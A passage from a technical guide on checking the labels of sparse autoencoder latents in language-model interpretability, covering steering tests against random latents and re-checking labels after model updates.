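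| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | The new label fails too, so the latent may need retraining |

5. Test what the latent does, if anyone will use its label to steer the model or explain its behaviour. Force the latent up and down, and compare the results with those for random latents, as Vetter and colleagues did. This step has the strongest published support. Liu and colleagues found that even when a latent had reliable descriptions of both its inputs and its effects, the two usually didn't match. It helps to keep the two kinds of label apart. *SAE Interprets MoE* does so by starting labels for effects with "Say" or "Don't Say".

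6. Repeat the checks after each model update. Chopra's fine-tuning results and Anthropic's observation that latents' effects changed during post-training both support this, though neither indicates how large an update has to be before labels fail. Relabelling everything each time may be unnecessary. A team could run the old and new models over the same saved transcripts, compare where each latent fires, and start with the latents that have changed most and those its monitor depends on.
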